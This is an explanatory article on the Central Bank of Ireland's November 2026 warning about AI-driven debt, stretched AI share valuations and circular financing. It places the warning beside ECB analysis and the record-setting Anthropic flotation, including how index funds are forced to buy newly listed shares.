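# The Central Bank of Ireland's November 2026 warning on AI shares

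## What did the Central Bank of Ireland warn of in November 2026?

The Central Bank of Ireland's Financial Stability Review, published twice a year, describes the main threats to the country's financial system and assesses how well the system could withstand them. The review of 19 November 2026 warned that companies were borrowing heavily to build artificial intelligence (AI), that investors were paying high prices for shares in the companies involved, and that growth in the world economy had come to depend on AI spending. Gabriel Makhlouf, the bank's governor, said in a statement that risks from abroad were rising and that Ireland could not take the resilience of its financial system for granted.

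AI debt was one of four risks the bank named, along with government debt, geopolitical tension and cyber attacks. Shares in Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, started trading on the same day, and The Irish Times put both events in its headline, *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026). In its summary line, the newspaper linked the warning to Ireland's heavy reliance on Big Tech for tax revenue and employment. Big Tech refers to the largest US technology companies, several of which have their European headquarters in Ireland.

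### The bank and its review

Ireland uses the euro, so its interest rates are set by the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which makes one policy for the whole currency area. Makhlouf sits on the council with the other national governors. The Central Bank of Ireland supervises financial firms, sharing that work with the ECB for the largest banks, and runs macroprudential policy at home. Macroprudential rules, such as extra capital for banks and limits on mortgage lending, are meant to protect the financial system as a whole. Ordinary supervision checks whether a given lender is sound, while macroprudential policy addresses the risk that many lenders, each sound on paper, have made the same mistake.

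The bank uses the review to explain what it does with these powers. According to the preface to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2025:II* (2025), the bank first identifies what could go wrong over the short to medium term, then examines whether the financial system would absorb such a shock or make it worse, and finally decides whether its own rules are tight enough. This assessment covers only the parts of the system that serve Irish households and businesses. Much of the financial industry in Ireland works for clients abroad, and the bank considers its direct effects on the domestic economy limited.

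The bank also states in that preface that the review covers bad outcomes that could happen, while its economic forecasts appear in a separate publication, the Quarterly Bulletin. In November 2025, the bank described the damage a fall in US share prices could do, and said in the same document that it expected the Irish economy to grow in each of the next three years. The November 2026 warning likewise describes a risk and is not a forecast, so another year of rising AI shares would not refute it, and a crash before Christmas would not show that the bank had predicted one.

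### The four risks

According to The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising*, an account of the bank's press release, the bank listed AI-driven debt financing first among the risks. It argued that global growth has held up but increasingly depends on investment in AI, most of which companies fund with borrowed money. High valuations add to the danger, as does circular financing, in which AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers fund one another and buy one another's products.

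The ECB had published its own *Financial Stability Review* (2026) a day earlier, with reasoning similar to the Irish bank's. In the foreword, the ECB observed that current valuations depend on very ambitious expectations about AI firms' earnings, that these firms keep adding debt, and that circular deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

The Central Bank of Ireland's list of risks began with AI debt, although headlines focused on AI shares. The bank had explained in November 2025 that raising money by selling shares generally poses less risk to financial stability than borrowing it. Someone who overpays for a share loses money, but a company that cannot repay a loan passes its loss to the lender. If the lender has also borrowed, the loss can spread to its own lenders.

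The bank still warned that a correction, meaning a sharp drop in share prices after a long rise, could make investors more nervous about lending to companies and governments. It could also cut consumer spending in the United States, because American households own so many shares.

The second item was sovereign risk, the risk from government debt. Yields on short-term and long-term government bonds, the return that investors demand for holding them, had risen. A government that pays more interest has less room to increase spending in the next downturn. The bank was also uneasy about the growing role in these markets of investors who buy with borrowed money, since they can make a fall in bond prices worse.

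The bank had described the mechanism a year earlier, in a passage on non-bank financial institutions (investment funds, insurers, pension funds and private lenders). When markets fall, savers withdraw money from funds, and the funds sell government bonds to pay them. Funds that have borrowed face demands for more collateral at the same time, and they sell too. This selling raises government borrowing costs just when governments most need to borrow.

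The bank's concern about geopolitical tension was mainly about the war in the Middle East. Energy prices had become the main driver of inflation in the euro area, and the bank expected oil and gas prices to stay volatile into 2027. It also said that advances in AI have made cyber attacks more sophisticated, larger and faster. Technical failures can cause similar disruption without an attack. The bank cited an example in its November 2025 review, an outage at Amazon Web Services that October that disrupted some British banks and the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase, which all depended on this one outside supplier.

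These risks are more worrying together because one shock could trigger others and amplify them. Makhlouf (2026), in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2026:1*, had given an example in May. A marked slowdown in the world economy, combined with tighter credit, could make investors reassess AI, private credit (lending outside the banks and the public bond markets), or both. The two are linked because AI companies now borrow in private credit markets.

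One can extend the example with the November list. Higher oil prices would keep inflation up, higher inflation would keep interest rates up, and companies that have borrowed to build data centres would pay more for their next loan. Nobody at the bank has quantified these effects, and a similar account could fit most financial crises. But the example still matters for reading the AI warning, because AI shares could fall even if AI performs exactly as its backers hope this year. The trouble might start in the Persian Gulf or in the bond market.

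### Rising risks, unchanged rules

Makhlouf said that risks were rising, but announced that the Central Bank would leave its macroprudential policy unchanged for bank capital, mortgages and non-banks. This seems odd, since greater risk might be a reason to make banks hold more capital.

In May Makhlouf kept the countercyclical capital buffer, a reserve that banks build up in good years to draw on in bad ones, at 1.5%. His reason still seems to apply. By the Central Bank's internal estimates, Irish banks have little direct exposure to the shares of large US technology companies or to the core of the private credit business. But a shock in those markets could hurt them indirectly, by weakening the economy and leaving their own borrowers struggling to repay.

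In November he said those borrowers were in decent shape. Most households and businesses had healthy balance sheets, and loans were performing well by historical standards, but he said some groups were clearly more vulnerable.

Macroprudential rules act on lenders, funds and borrowers. They do not affect how much tax a multinational pays in Dublin or how many people it employs there, and if the Irish state depends too much on a handful of companies, only the government can address that. The decision to leave the rules unchanged is therefore little evidence of how seriously the bank takes that dependence. It does suggest that the bank saw no new weakness in Irish lending that called for tighter rules.

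### Who said what about tax and jobs

According to The Dublin Channel, the press release describes Ireland as "particularly exposed" to global risks because it is a small, open economy with a large financial sector and a lot of multinational activity. The warning is about global risks in general, including energy prices and bond markets. The Dublin Channel's account does not mention tax revenue, Big Tech or Anthropic.

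The Tuam Herald's *Central Bank warns global risks could threaten Ireland's financial resilience* (2026) reported on the same review but did not mention AI debt or AI share prices. It attributed Ireland's exposure to the country's open economy and the size of its financial sector, covered cyber attacks and energy, and quoted Makhlouf at length.

The phrase "heavy reliance on Big Tech groups for tax revenues and employment" is The Irish Times's wording, though it may well reflect something Cassidy said at the briefing, where the newspaper had a photographer. The newspaper's wording is narrower than that of the press release, which refers to "multinational activity" rather than Big Tech, and to a general exposure to events abroad rather than an exposure to AI shares.

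The Central Bank of Ireland certainly holds the underlying idea. It made the point more sharply, and in its own name, in November 2025, when it wrote that government finances were "overly reliant" on corporation tax, the tax on company profits. It added that a few highly globalised industries accounted for a disproportionate share of output, employment, corporation tax and export earnings. Makhlouf (2025) repeated this in his opening remarks in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2025:2* and called it a concentration risk.

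The Central Bank of Ireland repeated the tax part of the argument in May, in *Global risks to Irish financial system have intensified* (2026). It said that budget surpluses depend on corporation tax and that the state would be running a deficit without it.

The newspaper's line is a roughly fair summary of what the bank believes about Irish tax, but the link to AI is weaker. When the bank named the globalised industries in 2025, its examples were pharmaceuticals and information and communications technology. A drug company's Irish profits have very little to do with the price of Nvidia shares, so only part of the concentration is in industries that AI could disrupt.

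In the same passage, the bank also feared that changes in trade policy, regulation or tax rules would make Ireland less attractive to foreign investors. In May the bank had said more loosely that the state would be exposed if the world economy weakened or if something affected multinational activity. An AI slump could do either. But Ireland's dependence on these companies does not by itself show that it will lose tax revenue if their shares fall, because the state taxes their profits, not their share prices.

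### Three reviews in twelve months

The November 2026 warning was the third in a year to mention AI. Comparing it with the earlier two helps show how much of it was new.

| | November 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks the bank put first | Stretched market valuations; trade and economic uncertainty | Energy shock; high valuations, especially in AI; cyber attacks | AI-driven debt; government debt; geopolitical tension; cyber attacks |
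| Borrowing to build AI | In the review and the slides for analysts, but not in the governor's opening remarks | In the press release and the governor's opening remarks | First on the list |
| Why Ireland is "particularly exposed" | Open economy; reliance on US investment | Imported energy; international trade | Small open economy; large financial sector; multinationals |
| Macroprudential policy | Countercyclical buffer kept at 1.5% | Countercyclical buffer kept at 1.5% | No change |

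Of the three reviews, the one from November 2025 was most plainly about share prices. The Central Bank of Ireland titled its press release that month *Stretched valuations in global markets and economic uncertainty are the main risks* (2025). According to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns of risks to Ireland amid 'stretched' US tech valuations* (2025), Cassidy pointed out that the ten largest US companies had produced 45% of the S&P 500's gains since April 2025.

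Lenders seemed as relaxed as shareholders. The extra interest that financially solid American companies paid on their bonds, compared with the US government, had fallen to its lowest since 1998. The bank saw a mismatch between these prices and an uncertain world. It warned that a disorderly fall could reach the Irish economy through several channels, and the Irish Examiner's *'Disorderly correction' to AI-fuelled surge in US stocks could 'spill over'* took its title from the bank's wording.

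By May 2026 there was a war in the Middle East. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2026 I* (2026) put energy first and AI valuations second in a graphic of three numbered risks. Makhlouf described AI as one of several weaknesses that predated the war and still mattered. His remarks now covered debt and circular deals as well as share prices.

The Central Bank of Ireland had made the core point of its November 2026 warning a year earlier. The overview of the November 2025 review has a sentence on the growing role of borrowing at companies investing heavily in AI, and the main text mentions large bond issues. In a slide of main messages for analysts, the Central Bank of Ireland (2025) went further and warned that trouble at these companies could spread to their creditors. In November 2026, the bank put this point at the top of the press release.

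Some of that move reflects a change in the facts. In 2025 the bank described AI companies' large bond issues as a recent shift. A year later, in The Dublin Channel's account, borrowing pays for most AI investment, and global growth increasingly depends on that investment. If both are right, a halt to the lending would do more damage now than in 2025. The account gives no figures for either, so the size of the change is hard to judge from the warning alone.

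The evidence on government debt and energy is clearer. In autumn 2025 the bank remarked on how little extra interest investors demanded from the weaker euro area governments, and falling energy prices were helping to lower inflation. By November 2026 the ECB described government bond yields as at multi-year highs, and energy was pushing inflation up.

Other parts of the warning have hardly changed. The bank said in all three reviews that several risks striking together would be especially dangerous, although in May it added that this had become more likely. Makhlouf's line about not taking resilience for granted was not new either, as Holmes reported much the same message from the May launch in *Global financial risks have intensified this year, Central Bank governor says*.

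The Central Bank has now called Ireland "particularly exposed" three times in a row, each time for a different reason: first American investment, then imported fuel, then the financial sector and the multinationals. All of these reasons have applied for years. Because Ireland is a small country that depends on trade and foreign capital, the bank would probably have used the phrase in November 2026 whatever had happened to AI shares.

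The ECB's press release of 18 November, *Risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions* (2026), has three of the Central Bank of Ireland's four themes in its title. The two institutions belong to the same system and look at the same markets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

In November 2026, Governor Makhlouf added "any potential disruptive labour market implications from AI" to the things that could weaken Irish households and businesses, which seems to be new in his own statements. His opening remarks in November 2025 and May 2026 had treated AI as a danger to markets and, in May, to computer security. The bank had come close to the newer concern in May, when, The Journal reported, it said that trouble could follow if AI exceeded expectations as well as if it disappointed them, because rapid success would disrupt other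 industries, particularly software. AI could therefore cause job losses by succeeding or a market correction by disappointing investors, and Ireland could be exposed to both because it is home to so many software companies.

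## Why do central banks think AI shares could fall sharply?

Buying a share means paying now for profits the company has yet to earn, and investors in AI companies are counting on very large profits. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), cited market analysts' forecasts in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November 2026. The analysts expected earnings per share at technology companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, to grow by around 45% a year for the next three to five years. At that pace, earnings per share would triple in three years and grow more than sixfold in five.

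The ECB thinks AI could raise long-term economic growth, but it worries that share prices are so high that merely good results could disappoint investors.

### What a 45% growth forecast does to a share price

A hypothetical company earns €1 billion this year, and its share price assumes that profits will grow by 45% a year, reaching about €3 billion in three years. Investors then learn that profits will grow by 20% a year, reaching €1.7 billion. That is fast growth for most companies, but it leaves profits 43% lower than investors expected. If investors keep paying the same price for each euro of expected profit, the shares fall by 43%. The fall would probably be larger in practice, because investors also pay less per euro of profit when a company grows more slowly.

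Rising interest rates are another reason, because they reduce what future profits are worth today. At 4% interest, €100 that arrives in ten years is worth about €68 today. At 6% it is worth about €56, or 17% less. The same rise in rates takes only 2% off the value of €100 that arrives next year, so companies whose profits lie furthest ahead lose the most when rates go up. The ECB noted in its review that major central banks were tightening policy as energy prices pushed up inflation, and that markets expected more increases. According to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026), some members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee had floated a rise of half a percentage point for December.

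These companies also make up an unusually large part of the market. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the ECB on "extreme market concentration" in US technology and AI-related firms, which the ECB thinks makes an abrupt fall more likely. Many of these firms sell to one another, and all of them depend on demand for AI, so a bad quarter at one is bad news for the rest. Index funds typically buy companies in proportion to their market value, so someone who saves for a pension through one owns a lot of AI shares without having picked any.

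Big Tech made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value but earned only 20.8% of its profits, according to a calculation that MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries market news, attributed to the ECB's November 2025 review. If that is right, investors were paying about 70% more for a dollar of Big Tech's profit than for a dollar of profit from the other companies in the index. The figure is second-hand and a year old, and it does not prove that the shares were overpriced, because a dollar of fast-growing profit is worth more than a dollar of stagnant profit. But it gives a rough idea of how much of the price depended on future growth.

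### How debt passes the loss on

The Central Bank of Ireland pointed out in 2025 that borrowing can spread losses beyond shareholders. Colliander (2026) wrote in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that the AI boom no longer concerned only the stock market, because companies increasingly pay for construction with loans and bonds.

Suppose a data centre costs €10 billion, and its owners put up €2 billion and borrow €8 billion. If demand disappoints and the building and its chips turn out to be worth €7 billion, the owners lose their €2 billion and the lenders lose €1 billion. If the owners had borrowed only €5 billion, the lenders would have lost nothing.

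Much of the borrowing does not appear as a debt of the company that will use the data centre. Puga and five colleagues (2026) examined these arrangements in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a box in the ECB's review, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported their findings in the Fortune article *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. A hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, signs a contract to use buildings and chips that someone else owns. The owner then borrows against the promised payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre goes into use.

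Lichtenberg's example is Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Meta built it through a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. This arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds had a credit rating of A+ but yielded 6.58%, which looks high for that rating. One of the ECB's concerns is that bond investors may not believe the ratings.

The ECB estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic together had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities they reported. A day earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a total of more than $3 trillion for seven large technology companies. That total included leases that had not started, guarantees of what assets will be worth when a lease ends, and take-or-pay contracts, under which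 the customer pays whether or not it uses the service. The two totals are not directly comparable because the central banks looked at different companies and used different methods.

These trillions are mostly payments due in future years, and the companies will get computing capacity in return. The total may also include some capacity twice. If an AI company commits to renting computing capacity from Amazon, and Amazon commits to renting the building from a developer, the total includes both commitments unless the ECB removes the overlap.

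The commitments are dangerous because a company cannot easily get out of them. A company that builds with its own money can stop when sales disappoint, but one that has signed for years of computing has to keep paying. As each data centre opens, more of the debt moves onto the company's balance sheet. The ECB expects this to gradually worsen the companies' debt ratios and credit ratings if earnings disappoint.

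Alphabet or Microsoft could keep paying data centre owners for a long time with income from advertising or office software. A young AI company has no comparable income. If it stops paying, the owner of the data centre may be unable to repay its own lenders, who would be left with a claim on ageing chips. Lichtenberg's summary of the ECB's concerns includes loans that outlast the assets they financed.

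### Big Tech's bonds in Europe

US technology companies now borrow in euros as well as dollars. They had sold €40 billion of bonds in the EU market by the start of September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Le Big tech affollano i mercati Ue* (2026). The ECB's review has a separate box on what these bonds mean for investors. In August, ECB economists warned on the bank's blog that the new bonds could draw investors away from government debt, which would raise European governments' borrowing costs, as Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe* reported.

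By November, ECB analysis had found no significant effect from the hyperscalers' bonds on government bond yields, and only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds, Lagarde wrote. Investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly while also buying more government bonds. She saw a benefit too, because well-known American borrowers might attract more investors to the euro bond market. But the hyperscalers were paying more to borrow in both currencies, so lenders had started to charge for the volume of debt. She expected much more borrowing in the coming years, from a wider range of companies, and called its effect on yields uncertain.

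Lagarde expected any shock to reach Europe mainly through falling share prices and contagion between markets, because euro area holdings of AI debt were still low. Two weeks later, the Central Bank of Ireland ranked AI debt first among its concerns. The two views are compatible if the Irish bank was thinking of the world economy, where a halt to lending would stop the construction that now supports growth. For European savers in late 2026, however, a fall in share prices was the more immediate danger.

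### Sales that the seller pays for

Circular financing makes it harder to judge whether the profit forecasts are reasonable. For example, a chipmaker might invest €10 billion in an AI company in return for shares, and the AI company might then spend that money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker would report €10 billion of extra sales, and the AI company would report that it had raised €10 billion and owned many chips, even though nobody outside the two companies had bought anything.

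Suppose the chips cost €4 billion to make and the chipmaker records a profit of €6 billion on them. If investors expect the same profit every year, and value the company at 20 times its annual profit, they add €120 billion to its market value. But the chipmaker has spent €4 billion in cash and received a stake in an AI company. If that company finds paying customers, the stake is worth having and the deal was a sensible way to help a buyer get started. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and one of its best customers.

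Real deals have some of the same features. Lichtenberg reports that Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, which also buys computing power from them. When those stakes rise in value, Alphabet and Amazon record the gain as "other income", so part of their reported profit comes from a customer's rising valuation. According to the ECB's box, deals between chipmakers and their customers "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider".

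Sellers in many industries lend to their buyers. Carmakers often do, and this causes little alarm because car buyers repay the loans from salaries that don't come from the carmaker. The equivalent income in AI would come from the people and businesses that pay to use the models. If that income grows quickly enough to cover the chips and the interest, circular deals only speed up investment. If it doesn't, the deals will have temporarily hidden the shortfall.

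### What could change investors' minds

The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) highlights two of the ECB's possible triggers, financing concerns and competition from cheaper AI models. If lenders charge more interest or refuse to renew loans, companies that depend on outside money would slow construction, and chipmakers' sales would be among the first to fall.

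Lagarde's example of a cheaper rival is an open-source model, which users can download and run themselves. If it does nearly the same work for much less money, companies with expensive data centres have to cut their prices. People might then use more AI than ever while the companies that built it bring in less revenue than forecast.

She also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and grid connections. A data centre earns nothing while it waits for electricity, but the interest on its loans is still due. Finally, profits could fall short of expectations. Lagarde noted that markets had already reacted to weak results and spending announcements from large US technology companies, which she read as a sign of how sensitive investors had become to the returns on AI investment.

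### The falls of autumn 2026

AI shares were already falling when the ECB and the Central Bank of Ireland published their reviews. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, both among the ECB's triggers. Shares also fell because investors wondered whether the Democrats' recent victory in the US midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

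Chip shares did worse. They fell by more than 10% in both October and November, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The VIX, which measures how much option traders expect US share prices to swing, had climbed to 27.7 by 18 November, according to a headline published alongside EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Its long-run average is around 20.

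The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, the Xinhua news agency reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was only half a percent lower than on 5 November, though prices had moved a good deal in between.

Shareholders lost a lot of money, but there is less evidence of other damage. Companies usually postpone flotations when buyers are scarce, but Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after the plunge. The ECB wrote on 18 November that government bond markets had remained orderly and that euro area banks were well placed to absorb shocks. The Central Bank of Ireland saw no deterioration in Irish loans that would justify tighter rules.

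A month is too short to draw many conclusions, though, because developers plan data centres well ahead and American households may take several quarters to cut their spending after their savings shrink. The fall was also modest compared with the rise before it, so many investors still had gains. AI shares fell quickly in the autumn without credit markets immediately falling too, but the drop was too mild to test what happens when a large AI borrower cannot pay.

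### How close is the comparison with 2000?

The ECB compared the AI boom to both the dotcom bubble and the subprime bubble, in which American lenders gave mortgages to people who could not afford them. It also suggested that a wave of large flotations could be a sign of the excessive optimism seen late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

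In the dotcom crash, the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Investors had correctly expected the internet to change the economy, but they misjudged how soon it would make money and which companies would benefit.

The best argument against the comparison is that AI companies are making large profits. Many companies that floated in the late 1990s had hardly any sales, let alone profits. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and kept $65.3 billion as net income, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Sales at Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to another EconoTimes headline. Growth of 45% a year looks less outlandish beside these figures.

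The technology is also improving quickly, in ways that businesses will pay for. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, described how GitHub, a software company owned by Microsoft, used AI to rebuild the program behind its coding agent. The new program had more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months to build. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000. If many companies can save that much, AI providers could sell far more than they do now.

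This is a serious case, and anyone who dismissed AI in 2024 as a product without customers was wrong. But it doesn't fully resolve the ECB's concern. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from companies that are building data centres, some of them with borrowed money. That revenue proves they are spending, but it is weak evidence that they will earn the money back. Amazon's cloud sales are better evidence, because ordinary businesses pay for much of that computing, although some of the money comes from Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested.

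Growth also gets harder as companies get bigger. If Amazon's cloud business kept growing by 39% a year for five years, its annual revenue would reach about $950 billion. And better tools do not automatically lead to more products that customers want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

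Profits did not protect shareholders in 2000 either. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was profitable and growing fast, but its shares still lost more than four fifths of their value. Its customers included telecoms companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic eventually filled those cables, but by then several of the companies that had laid them were bankrupt. AI data centres seem more like these cable networks than like the failed online shops that people tend to remember from the dotcom era.

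The subprime comparison is weaker. Lichtenberg compares today's leases with Citigroup's announcement in December 2007 that it would take $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles back onto its balance sheet. Those vehicles funded long-term assets with short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the vehicles faced having to sell all their assets at once.

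Data centre debt tends to run for much longer, and the ECB objects partly that it runs too long, which could leave lenders with obsolete chips. But lenders who have committed their money for decades cannot all demand it back at once, so an AI debt crisis would probably unfold more slowly than the one in 2008. Lichtenberg describes the ECB's scenario as Citigroup's moment "in slow motion".

### Two years of warnings

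Central banks have given similar warnings since at least November 2024, when the ECB worried that the market's dependence on a few large firms might point to an AI-related bubble (investingLive, *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks*, 2024). The Nasdaq then stood at about 19,000. Even after the falls of autumn 2026 it was more than a quarter higher, so anyone who sold because of the 2024 warning missed a large gain.

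The ECB warned again a year later. Channels TV's *ECB Warns Of Stretched AI Valuations, Sovereign Debt Risks* quoted its view that sentiment could change abruptly if AI companies failed to deliver the expected earnings. In May 2026, the ECB discussed how the AI industry finances itself and the danger to Europe if European financial firms lent more through American private credit, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026).

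In 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that AI valuations had become "more stretched", and its report estimated that a sharp fall in share prices, led by AI companies, could reduce Britain's GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, as AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reported. That is more than the British economy usually grows in a year, though it is the top of the range in a hypothetical case. Like the Central Bank of Ireland, the Bank of England thought that the risks had grown and that its banks could cope. The day it published the report, it also proposed loosening one of its capital rules for large domestic lenders.

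The number of warnings from central banks is weak evidence that a fall is near, because a central bank loses little if its warning comes to nothing but would be embarrassed to miss a crash. The change in the content of the warnings is more informative. In 2024 the ECB was worried about a handful of expensive shares. By November 2026 both the ECB and the Federal Reserve were counting trillions of dollars in commitments that did not appear on balance sheets.

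A central banker's warning can also come years before prices fall. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in share prices, and prices kept rising for more than three years. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen below its level on the day of his speech. The broader S&P 500 did not do so until early 2009, during a different crisis, so people can still argue about whether he was right.

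## What does Anthropic's flotation have to do with the warning?

The Irish Times connected Anthropic's flotation with the Central Bank of Ireland's warning. Coverage of the warning gives no sign that the bank itself mentioned Anthropic. The shared date looks like a coincidence, because the bank publishes its review on a regular schedule, while Anthropic's date depended on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which cleared the sale only the day before.

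Large flotations do matter to central banks, though. The ECB's review of 18 November has a special feature on them, *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), which considers flotations together with share issuance in general and funds that automatically buy the shares in an index. The feature came out a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, so it could not take their performance into account.

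### The largest flotation on record

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. It filed publicly on 26 October. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, put the original target at $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

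Press reports on the day put the money raised at $81.3 billion, already more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The total rose to $93.5 billion because the banks running the sale used an option to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the other $2 billion.

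Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, which are Anthropic's biggest expenses.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and for a time the company was worth more than $2 trillion (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17 (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026), leaving investors who had bought at the offer price up 17% and those who had bought at the opening price down 13%. US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

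The new shareholders have little say in how Anthropic spends their money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board. Shareholders who think Anthropic is buying too much computing power can sell their shares but cannot easily stop the purchases.

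### Why index funds have to buy

The public bought only about 6% of Anthropic. This matters because most large share indexes weight a company by the value of its tradable shares, known as its free float, rather than its full value.

In an invented example, the companies in an index have €10 trillion of tradable shares, and funds that track the index own a fifth of them, worth €2 trillion. A new company, Newco, floats at a value of €1 trillion but sells only 5% of its shares, so €50 billion of them are tradable. When Newco joins the index, it makes up about 0.5% of it, so the funds have to put 0.5% of their money, roughly €10 billion, into Newco. Index funds keep very little spare cash, so they raise this money by selling a little of everything else they own.

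The other companies' share prices barely move, because the funds sell only half a percent of their other holdings. But the funds try to buy a fifth of all the Newco shares available to buy, at about the same time and whatever the price. Traders who know the date can buy first and sell to the funds at a profit.

Newco's founders, employees and early backers have agreed not to sell their shares for a while, which is called a lock-up. Suppose the lock-up ends a year later and the tradable part of the company rises from 5% to 60%, or €600 billion. If prices have not changed, Newco now makes up 5.7% of the index and the funds need €113 billion of it. They have to buy another €103 billion of Newco and sell the same amount of other shares, ten times as much as the first time. Newco's price will probably fall if the insiders want to sell more than that, but the funds will have to bid it up if most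 insiders keep their shares.

Index providers used to limit the first round of buying by making new companies wait and turning away those with too few tradable shares. Some have relaxed these rules. According to Aristotle Capital, an American asset manager, Nasdaq cut its waiting period from 12 months to 15 days and dropped its minimum for tradable shares. FTSE Russell, another index provider, cut its wait to five days for the largest newcomers. The S&P 500's rules, including a one-year wait, did not change.

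Under Nasdaq's timetable, a company that began trading on 19 November could join the Nasdaq-100 index in December. Investors would by then have had only a few weeks to judge what it is worth, and Anthropic's first day of trading showed how unsettled that judgement can be. A fund that tracks the index would have to buy the shares anyway, while a fund manager who picks shares could wait for a few sets of quarterly results.

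Aristotle Capital estimated that index funds would at first have to buy $15–30 billion of shares in three newcomers worth nearly $4 trillion combined. That is a small amount in a US share market worth tens of trillions. If all three joined the S&P 500, they would initially make up between 0.5% and 1.8% of it. As lock-ups expired over the following 12 to 24 months, their weight would grow to between 4.5% and 7%, more than that of the whole energy sector.

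So the later release of insiders' shares is a bigger event than the flotation. At the first day's closing price, the part of Anthropic that the public did not buy was worth around $1.65 trillion. If its owners sold a tenth of that, they would bring about $165 billion of shares to the market, compared with $93.5 billion in the flotation.

Forced buying tends to hold a newcomer's price up, at least for a while, so it doesn't straightforwardly make a crash more likely. The concern is more about who owns the shares when the price eventually falls. Siciliano (2024), in an earlier ECB review, cited evidence that index investing may make shares move together more and may concentrate the market further in the largest companies. Index investing is less common in Europe's own share markets than in America's, but the ECB found that euro area investors were still exposed to it because they hold so many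 US shares. Many of the index funds that Europeans buy are legally based in Ireland.

### Do new shares mean that shares are too expensive?

Two days after the flotation, The Irish Times ran a column under the headline *Anthropic's IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble*. The usual argument is that owners and managers know their company better than outsiders do and sell shares when they think the price is too high. If many companies sell shares at once, the whole market may be overpriced.

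There is some evidence for this. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler, in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), looked at how American companies raised money between 1928 and 1997. The stock market tended to do badly in the year after companies raised an unusually large part of their money by selling shares rather than borrowing.

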